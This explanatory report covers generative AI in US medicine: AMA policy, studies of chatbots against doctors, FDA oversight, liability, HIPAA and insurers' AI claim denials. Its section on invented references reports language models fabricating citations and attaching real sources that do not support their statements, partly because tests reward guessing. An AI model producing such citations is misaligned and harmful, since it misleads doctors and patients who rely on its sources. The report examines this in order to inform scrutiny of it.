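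The AMA and the five specialty societies replied, without naming him, that such claims "diminish physician expertise" and could undermine trust. They mostly described what physicians do besides knowing things, such as asking questions, understanding each patient's circumstances and taking responsibility for the care they provide.

Ezekiel Emanuel, a cancer specialist and bioethicist, rejected Kennedy's hope that AI would contradict the medical establishment. He told Perrone that the secretary "obviously doesn't understand how AI works", because models draw on the same medical literature as the experts Kennedy distrusts. But Emanuel accepted that AI could outperform doctors. He had just co-written the *JAMA* article that concluded that, for the cognitive parts of medicine, AI alone "is likely to be better than physician-only or physician-AI hybrid care". Robert Wachter of the University of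 California, San Francisco, also expected AI to strengthen mainstream recommendations, though he agreed that it would give patients more insight into their health.

A spokesperson for Kennedy's department answered that Emanuel had described "one narrow use" of the technology, and that the aim was for patients to make better decisions "with their doctors". This was much milder than what Kennedy had said on stage.

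John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, objected to the *JAMA* article because some of the studies it surveyed were simulations. That is a fair objection to the vignette trials, but a weaker one to the emergency records and the AMIE study. Kennedy's wording goes further than any of these results. Outperforming two experienced physicians does not show that a system is better informed than any doctor in the country, including a specialist who has treated the patient's disease for 30 years.

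Rodman, a physician who worked on both the *Science* and AMIE studies, and his colleague Parsons accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis. They argue that clinicians must still weigh the individual patient's circumstances, accept risk and take responsibility for the outcome, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). Unlike Ehrenfeld's 2023 argument, theirs does not depend on AI being bad at diagnosis.

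### Invented references

In May 2025, the news outlet NOTUS reported that seven of the sources cited by the MAHA commission, which Kennedy chaired, did not exist. The *Washington Post* then found markers in the reference list that OpenAI's software leaves behind.

Next-word prediction makes it easy for a model to invent references. References follow a rigid pattern of authors, title, journal, year and page numbers, and training data contains a huge number of them. A famous paper's reference appears so often that the model can reproduce it. If the paper is obscure or doesn't exist, the model can still fill each slot with something likely, such as the surname of an asthma researcher followed by a journal that publishes asthma studies, and the result is a plausible but fictitious reference. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI added that common tests worsen the problem by giving no credit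 for "I don't know", which rewards models for guessing.

The warning about invented references is better attributed to the AMA than to Ehrenfeld. The AMA gave it in a June 2023 statement and in its November 2023 report on generative AI. Ehrenfeld did not give it in the April 2023 interview, the July 2023 podcast or the South by Southwest panel, where it was Claire Novorol who warned about hallucinations.

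The concern about invented references was well founded. Gravel and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT 20 medical questions and requested references. Of the 59 references they checked, 41 (69%) were fabricated. Most of the fabricated references named researchers who had published on the subject, so readers who recognized the names would have been more likely to be fooled.

Newer models invent fewer references. Linardon and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write literature reviews on three psychiatric conditions and found that about 20% of its 176 citations were fabricated. The rate was 6% for major depression and nearly 30% for body dysmorphic disorder, which has a much smaller literature. The difference is consistent with models reproducing references that were common in their training data and inventing the rest.

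A model with web search can link to a real page that does not support the sentence attached to it. Wu and colleagues (2025) checked medical answers from GPT-4o with web search and found that the cited sources did not support about 30% of individual statements. Doctors may find this error harder to catch than an invented reference, because a quick search for the title will not expose it. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so this figure is probably too high for the best models of late 2026, but readers still have to check separately whether a source exists and whether it supports the statement.

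### Patients who ask a chatbot first

Ehrenfeld said less about patients using chatbots on their own than about doctors using them. When his podcast host asked how patients felt about the technology, he cited a 2023 Pew poll in which 60% of Americans said they would be uncomfortable if their provider relied on AI. At South by Southwest he asked Novorol how people could vet health information from an AI platform, and she said this is often difficult for a layperson.

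People use chatbots for health information despite unease about doctors using AI. In a 2024 survey by KFF, a health policy research organization, about one in six US adults said they did so at least once a month. In KFF's 2026 survey, about a third said they had done so in the past year. The two figures do not measure growth because the questions covered different periods.

Bean and colleagues at Oxford ran the most direct test of whether using chatbots helps patients, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, and they did no better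 than the control group at choosing where to seek care. Participants left out important details and often failed to pick the right suggestion from the several a model offered.

Wachter took the study as evidence that patients "usually don't know what elements of a case are important". Emanuel and his co-author Abe Baker-Butler called it "just a bad study" in a reply that appears in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026). They pointed out that the participants were not ill and were passing on somebody else's symptoms. One participant turned "the worst headache" of a patient's life into a "bad headache", which a person in that much pain would be unlikely to do. Emanuel and Baker-Butler also cited a study by Zeltzer and colleagues of 461 real visits, in which AI interviewed the patients and its treatment recommendations were rated above the physicians'.

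The objection about role-playing is reasonable, but it does not refute the result. Real patients are often frightened or embarrassed, and may be wrong about which symptom matters. The counterexamples also involve systems designed to conduct an interview, whereas Bean and colleagues tested general-purpose chatbots that left people to decide what to type. AMIE's success with real patients in Boston suggests that much of the trouble arises when the chatbot does not lead the questioning. If so, better-designed chatbots could fix a good part of it.

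Chatbots may also be worth using even if they are not as good as doctors, because many people cannot see a doctor soon. Ehrenfeld told an audience at South by Southwest that the average wait for routine care was 49 days. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, according to Agweyu and colleagues, less than a tenth of the average in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. For people who cannot see a doctor soon, the fair comparison is between a chatbot and a search engine, or between a chatbot and no help at all. Bean and colleagues compared chatbots with search engines and found no advantage for the chatbots, though the models they tested are now about two years old.

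The AMA's position gives these patients little guidance. In 2023 it encouraged physicians to educate patients about the benefits and risks of chatbots. In its August 2026 framework, which Axios described, it insisted that doctors remain central to care, and Whyte has said that the association sees potential in the tools only within a care plan governed by a physician. For a patient who has a doctor, this amounts to sensible advice to prepare with the chatbot and take its answers to the appointment. The Boston patients did something close to this, and their doctors found AMIE's summaries useful. But a patient facing a seven-week wait still has to decide whether the symptom can wait that long, and the chatbots in the Oxford study did not help people make that kind of decision.

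## Policy and legal documents: oversight, liability and privacy

The AMA began asking for regulation of chatbots at its June 2023 annual meeting, where Ehrenfeld took office as president. Two societies of hand surgeons had proposed a resolution on GPT models, the type of software behind ChatGPT. According to Healthcare Brew's *AMA adopts proposal to protect patients*, the societies suggested that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) hold developers responsible for false medical claims. They also wanted the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to treat misleading medical advice from AI as an unfair or deceptive business practice.

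The House of Delegates combined three AI resolutions into one policy, H-480.935. Robeznieks, in *Educate patients about misleading AI-generated medical advice*, listed its four instructions to the AMA:

- Study the benefits and unforeseen consequences of large language models for the profession, and develop recommendations.
- Propose state and federal regulations, and report back at the 2024 annual meeting.
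- Work with the federal government to protect patients from false or misleading medical advice generated by AI.
- Support journals in writing rules on AI, under which authors disclose its use, check its text and do not list it as an author.

AMA policy governs only what the association itself will do and lobby for, so it does not bind doctors, hospitals or software companies.

In November 2023 the AMA's Board of Trustees approved a set of principles, which Ehrenfeld announced as the association's president. The AMA called for a "whole of government approach", meaning coordinated rules across federal agencies, and told health care organizations to have policies in place before adopting generative AI.

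Delegates were supposed to turn the principles into full policy in June 2024, the month Ehrenfeld's term ended, but they could not agree and postponed the decision. MDedge reported that some doubted that doctors could be open with patients about software the doctors did not know they were using. Christopher Libby, an emergency physician and informatician, asked, "How many people here can identify when algorithms are used in their EHR today?" Steven Kroft, a journal editor, objected that the draft did nothing to protect research from fake papers.

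The House adopted a revised version on November 12, 2024, five months after Ehrenfeld left office. It limited disclosure mostly to AI that affects medical decisions or access to care and called for journals to set rules for AI-written text.

### Why ChatGPT is not a medical device

In the report behind that policy, *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care*, AMA staff wrote that tools like ChatGPT "currently fall well outside the definition of a regulated medical device". The definition depends largely on what the maker intends the product to do. The retinal camera that Ehrenfeld praised needed FDA authorization because its maker sells it to diagnose one disease. OpenAI sells ChatGPT as a general assistant, so a user asking about a rash does not make it a medical device. Congress has also exempted several kinds of software, including programs for administrative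 support, so most paperwork tools don't need FDA review either.

With no regulator checking these tools, the AMA left much of the oversight to practices. Under the 2024 policy, a practice should set rules on false answers, outdated training data, bias, privacy, cybersecurity and liability before anyone uses generative AI. It should also train its staff and get adequate information from the developer. Physicians should review anything the software writes in their name. For a small practice, this means deciding who may use ChatGPT, for which tasks and with what patient information, and who checks the output. Many small practices would struggle to judge a model's training data, so they would probably find the simplest parts of this advice most useful.

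Regulation still had gaps in 2026. On April 22, the AMA wrote to three congressional caucuses about chatbots used for mental health support. It asked Congress to require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, and to bar them from posing as licensed clinicians or treating mental illness without regulatory review. It also asked Congress to discourage or ban advertising in these tools. The AMA wanted developers to add features that detect suicidal users, report harmful events and limit the data they keep.

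The letters also challenged the intended-use test. According to *AMA urges Congress to regulate chatbot use in mental health care*, the AMA wanted regulatory status to depend on what a product does, so that a company could not avoid review by declaring that its chatbot has no medical purpose. Reynolds reported that FDA review would begin when a chatbot's output functions as clinical care rather than general information. This would close a loophole, but the line is hard to draw inside a conversation. Within a minute, a general-purpose chatbot may say both that "dehydration can cause headaches," which is general information, and that "your headaches are probably from dehydration," which is close to a diagnosis.

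The FDA is considering the same problem. In a 2026 discussion paper described by Digital Health Insights, it asked whether its risk-based rules are enough for software with practically endless possible outputs. The AMA responded in October by calling for risk-based oversight. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the agency to keep its current approach.

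### Who should pay when an algorithm is wrong

Ehrenfeld gave Healthcare Dive an example in June 2023. A large health system buys an algorithm from another company and builds it into the EHR. A doctor relies on its output, perhaps without knowing the algorithm is there, and something goes wrong. Ehrenfeld did not think the doctor should be "on the hook".

Ehrenfeld wanted liability to fall on whoever is best placed to prevent the harm, which he expected would often be the developer or the organization that bought or installed the software. The AMA had already taken this position in 2019. It resembles Guido Calabresi's idea of the "cheapest cost avoider" in the economics of accident law, which holds that the party able to prevent an accident most cheaply will have a reason to do so if it has to pay for the accident.

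A made-up example shows why this party may not be the doctor. Suppose a tool is wrong for one patient in 20, and each doctor uses it on 40 patients a year. Each doctor would see about two errors a year, too few to tell a faulty product from bad luck. A hospital with 300 such doctors would have about 600 errors to examine, and the developer could compare errors across many hospitals.

The argument works less well for ChatGPT. When a doctor opens it on a phone to ask about a drug dose, no hospital has chosen the tool, the doctor knows they are using it, and only the doctor knows the patient. Ehrenfeld's own principle would probably leave much of the liability with that doctor.

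In the July 2023 AMA podcast, Ehrenfeld predicted that making doctors liable would "kill the market". In his interview with TechNation, he limited the warning to rules that put liability solely on the end user, and said that many companies and trade associations agreed with him. The prediction is untested because no such rule took effect. Physicians' use of AI grew quickly between 2023 and 2024 while the law was still unsettled, so legal uncertainty alone did not stop them, though they may have kept to safer uses because of it.

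### The federal proposal and the final rule

Ehrenfeld said in the podcast that an active federal proposal would hold physicians "solely liable" for harm from an algorithm they relied on. He did not name it, but he almost certainly meant a 2022 Department of Health and Human Services proposal under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money.

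If so, his description was too broad. The proposal concerned discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability, so it would not have covered a cancer that an algorithm missed for some other reason. It applied to hospitals and insurers as well as doctors, and it did not release developers from product liability law. He had some grounds for concern, however, because the department said that providers would not be liable for algorithms they had not developed but could be liable for decisions they made relying on them.

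The department completed the rule in 2024. It kept the ban on discriminating through algorithms and added a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to find tools that might discriminate and to reduce the harm. One such tool is a formula for kidney function that adjusts for race. The department said it might judge whether efforts were reasonable by considering a provider's size and resources, whether the provider used the tool as intended, and what the developer had disclosed.

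| | Ehrenfeld's description | 2022 proposal | 2024 final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What harm? | Any harm from the algorithm | Discrimination | Discrimination |
| Who is responsible? | Physicians alone | Providers and insurers that receive federal money | The same |
| What must they do? | Not stated | Avoid discriminating through algorithms | The same, and make reasonable efforts to find and reduce the risk |

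The final rule falls far short of making doctors solely liable, and it considers some of the factors Ehrenfeld wanted included, such as whether the developer had warned the user. It still gives doctors a new legal duty, which the AMA "strongly opposed" while supporting the ban on discrimination. The duty to make reasonable efforts took effect in May 2025. That October, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's protections for gender identity but left in place the duty to look for bias by race, age or disability.

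Ehrenfeld also supported a second federal rule, on transparency in EHRs, because doctors can do little to check a hidden algorithm. He told TechNation that doctors received very little information about how AI in their records worked or how its makers had trained it. Since January 2025, companies that sell certified EHRs have had to disclose specific facts about the predictive tools they supply, including whether a tool uses patients' demographic data. This duty falls almost entirely on the EHR company rather than the AI developer, and it may not cover a tool that the hospital bought separately, as in Ehrenfeld's example. In December 2025, the office that wrote the rule proposed dropping these disclosure requirements as part of a deregulation package.

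### Does the argument just protect doctors?

In the AMA's 2024 report, staff wrote that "physicians are ultimately responsible for the appropriate selection and use" of products in clinical practice, and they made no exception for AI. This partly answers the reasonable suspicion that a doctors' lobby just wants somebody else to pay for doctors' mistakes. A doctor who chooses a tool with no clinical validation, or uses it on patients it was not designed for, could face a negligence claim. Claiming not to know how the tool works would probably weaken the defense.

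That passage describes the law as the AMA understands it. In the accompanying policy, the AMA asked for more protection. It said that doctors who had no reason to know about a tool's problems should not be liable for its performance, and that if an employer requires doctors to use a tool and this prevents them from reducing the risk, the employer should be liable. It also said that a company that enforces a gag clause, a contract term that stops users from discussing a product's flaws, should be liable for any harm.

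The AMA expanded on this in October 2026 with a framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the AMA also criticizes indemnification clauses, in which a customer agrees to cover the vendor's legal losses. In November the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended, and for laws requiring AI companies to carry liability insurance.

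This is fair to patients only if lawmakers pass both parts. Bettelheim described a wrongful death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities, in which the developer escaped liability because its license left final medical decisions to doctors. If a state shielded the doctor and courts kept accepting such licenses, an injured patient's family might have nobody to sue.

The AMA's position also has a tension that insurance would not fix. The AMA wants physicians to be able to override AI in nearly all medical decisions to protect patients, but the experiments with planted errors suggest that doctors often fail to notice bad advice. This supports Ehrenfeld's claim that the end user is often not the person best able to prevent harm, but it also makes the physician's final say a weaker safeguard. If doctors' review does catch errors, they should bear some liability for reviewing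 carelessly; otherwise, the AMA needs a different reason to insist on that review.

### When HIPAA covers a chatbot

Ehrenfeld said in the podcast that patients would not trust AI unless their health data was protected. HIPAA, the US law on patient information, applies only to health insurers, most health care providers, and contractors that handle patient information for them, although many Americans assume it protects their health data everywhere. These contractors, known under HIPAA as "business associates", must sign an agreement that binds them to the law's privacy and security rules.

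| Who types, and what | Where | Does HIPAA apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor, about an identifiable patient | A personal chatbot account | Yes, and the doctor has probably broken it |
| A doctor, about an identifiable patient | A tool whose vendor has signed a business associate agreement | Yes, to both doctor and vendor |
| A doctor, with the patient properly de-identified | Any chatbot | No |
| A patient, about their own health | A consumer chatbot | No |
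| A patient, about their own health | A chatbot that their clinic provides | Usually yes |

A doctor who pastes a patient's name and symptoms into a personal ChatGPT account to draft a referral letter has disclosed protected information to OpenAI, which has no agreement with the practice. Deleting the name is not enough, because the usual method of de-identification removes 18 kinds of identifier, including dates of treatment and most details of where the patient lives. The AMA considers even this method outdated, since modern computers can often be used to identify the patient from the remaining data.

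If the patient types the same symptoms into the same chatbot, or even uploads their full medical record, HIPAA does not apply, because OpenAI is not working for the patient's doctor. Law professor Glenn Cohen warned in Harvard Law Today's *Does HIPAA protect what you tell ChatGPT?* (2026) that sharing medical records with AI can expose people to new risks.

Other laws offer some protection. The FTC can act against a company that breaks its own privacy promises, though the AMA regards the agency as under-resourced for this work. Some states have also passed health privacy laws that reach beyond HIPAA. The AMA's *AI chatbots for health* warns patients that a chatbot's privacy protections "may differ from a physician's practice". This is rather mild, given that HIPAA usually doesn't apply to chatbots.

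The AMA reported that some companies had advertised software as "HIPAA compliant" even though the law did not cover those companies, which can mislead people. Its 2024 policy calls for giving people the right to opt out of having generative AI tools use their data, or to have that data deleted.

### The two surveys

Ehrenfeld cited two surveys in the podcast to show how patients felt. The first was the Pew poll in which 60% of Americans were uncomfortable with their provider relying on AI. Pew published it in February 2023 but had questioned about 11,000 adults in mid-December 2022, roughly two weeks after ChatGPT came out, so few of them could have had much experience with it. The question was also about diagnosis and treatment, so the answers don't show how patients feel about AI that drafts notes, the use Ehrenfeld recommended.

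The second was the AMA's own 2021 survey, which he said found that 94% of patients wanted strong laws to govern the use of their health data. The survey came before ChatGPT, and it is better evidence of a general demand for privacy law than of support for any particular rule. Almost anyone will favor strong laws when the question mentions no drawbacks, so the answers cannot show whether patients would accept, for example, a less capable chatbot in return for stricter limits on data. Many people now give chatbots health information that HIPAA does not protect, though some may wrongly believe it does.

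### From regulatory flexibility to government-wide oversight

In March 2023, Ehrenfeld and DiGiorgio asked the FDA for "regulatory flexibility" and wanted useful AI to emerge from a competitive market. They argued for lighter rules on tools that improve workflow than on those that diagnose, and suggested that insurers use AI to improve their reviews of treatment. Within nine months, Ehrenfeld was the public spokesman for an AMA campaign that sought government-wide oversight and limits on insurers' use of AI.

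Much of this is consistent. The editorial's distinction between workflow and diagnosis is a form of risk-based regulation, which the AMA also supports. According to the 2024 report, administrative tools may need less transparency than clinical ones. Coordinated oversight can also be simpler to comply with than separate rules from each agency. *AMA outlines 4 AI policy priorities*, from Becker's Physician Leadership, reports that the AMA called for a whole-of-government approach in a statement to a Senate committee and warned that fragmented or duplicative rules could slow adoption.

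The details of the AMA's 2024 policy are harder to reconcile with the editorial. Under the policy, a doctor should document in the medical record any use of AI that directly affects that record. An AI scribe writes part of the record, so the policy adds a documentation step to the kind of tool that the editorial proposed to free from regulation and judge by whether it reduced clicks. The AMA also asks developers for many disclosures, from the origin of the training data to the makeup of the design team. Large companies can provide these more easily than the small competitors hoped for in the editorial. DiGiorgio had research funding from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, and may have been keener on deregulation than Ehrenfeld was, but the editorial presents the view as shared.

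Whether the editorial's proposal conflicts with the AMA's position depends on how insurers use the software. The editorial proposed tracking surgeons' cases to find those who consistently had good, cost-effective reasons to operate. If an insurer then waived prior authorization for those surgeons, the AMA would have little to object to, since it accepts AI that speeds up approvals. If the insurer used the same scores to refuse operations by other surgeons, it would violate the AMA's demand that insurers base decisions on each patient's needs. The editorial did not address this use.

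The AMA had reason to worry about it. Its 2024 report cites ProPublica's finding that Cigna had denied 300,000 claims in two months after spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to 100 hours of review for all of them:

300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours

The report also cites lawsuits against UnitedHealthcare and Humana over a model called nH Predict. Patients claimed that 90% of its denials were wrong. That figure comes from denials that patients appealed, and very few patients appeal, so the error rate across all denials could be quite different. These cases involved older kinds of software, not generative AI.

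In June 2023 the AMA called for a doctor or other qualified professional to examine a patient's records before an insurer denies care. Ehrenfeld told TechNation that the policy was meant to keep "humans in the loop". The 2024 version requires the reviewer to be a physician in the same specialty. California passed a law in September 2024 that stops insurers from letting AI alone deny care as medically unnecessary. In January 2026 Medicare began a trial in six states in which technology companies use AI to help screen requests for certain treatments and receive a share of the savings. A clinician must make any decision to refuse. In June 2026 the AMA called for annual audits of insurers' AI review tools, and extra audits whenever a company significantly changes the model, its training data or the clinical guidelines behind it.
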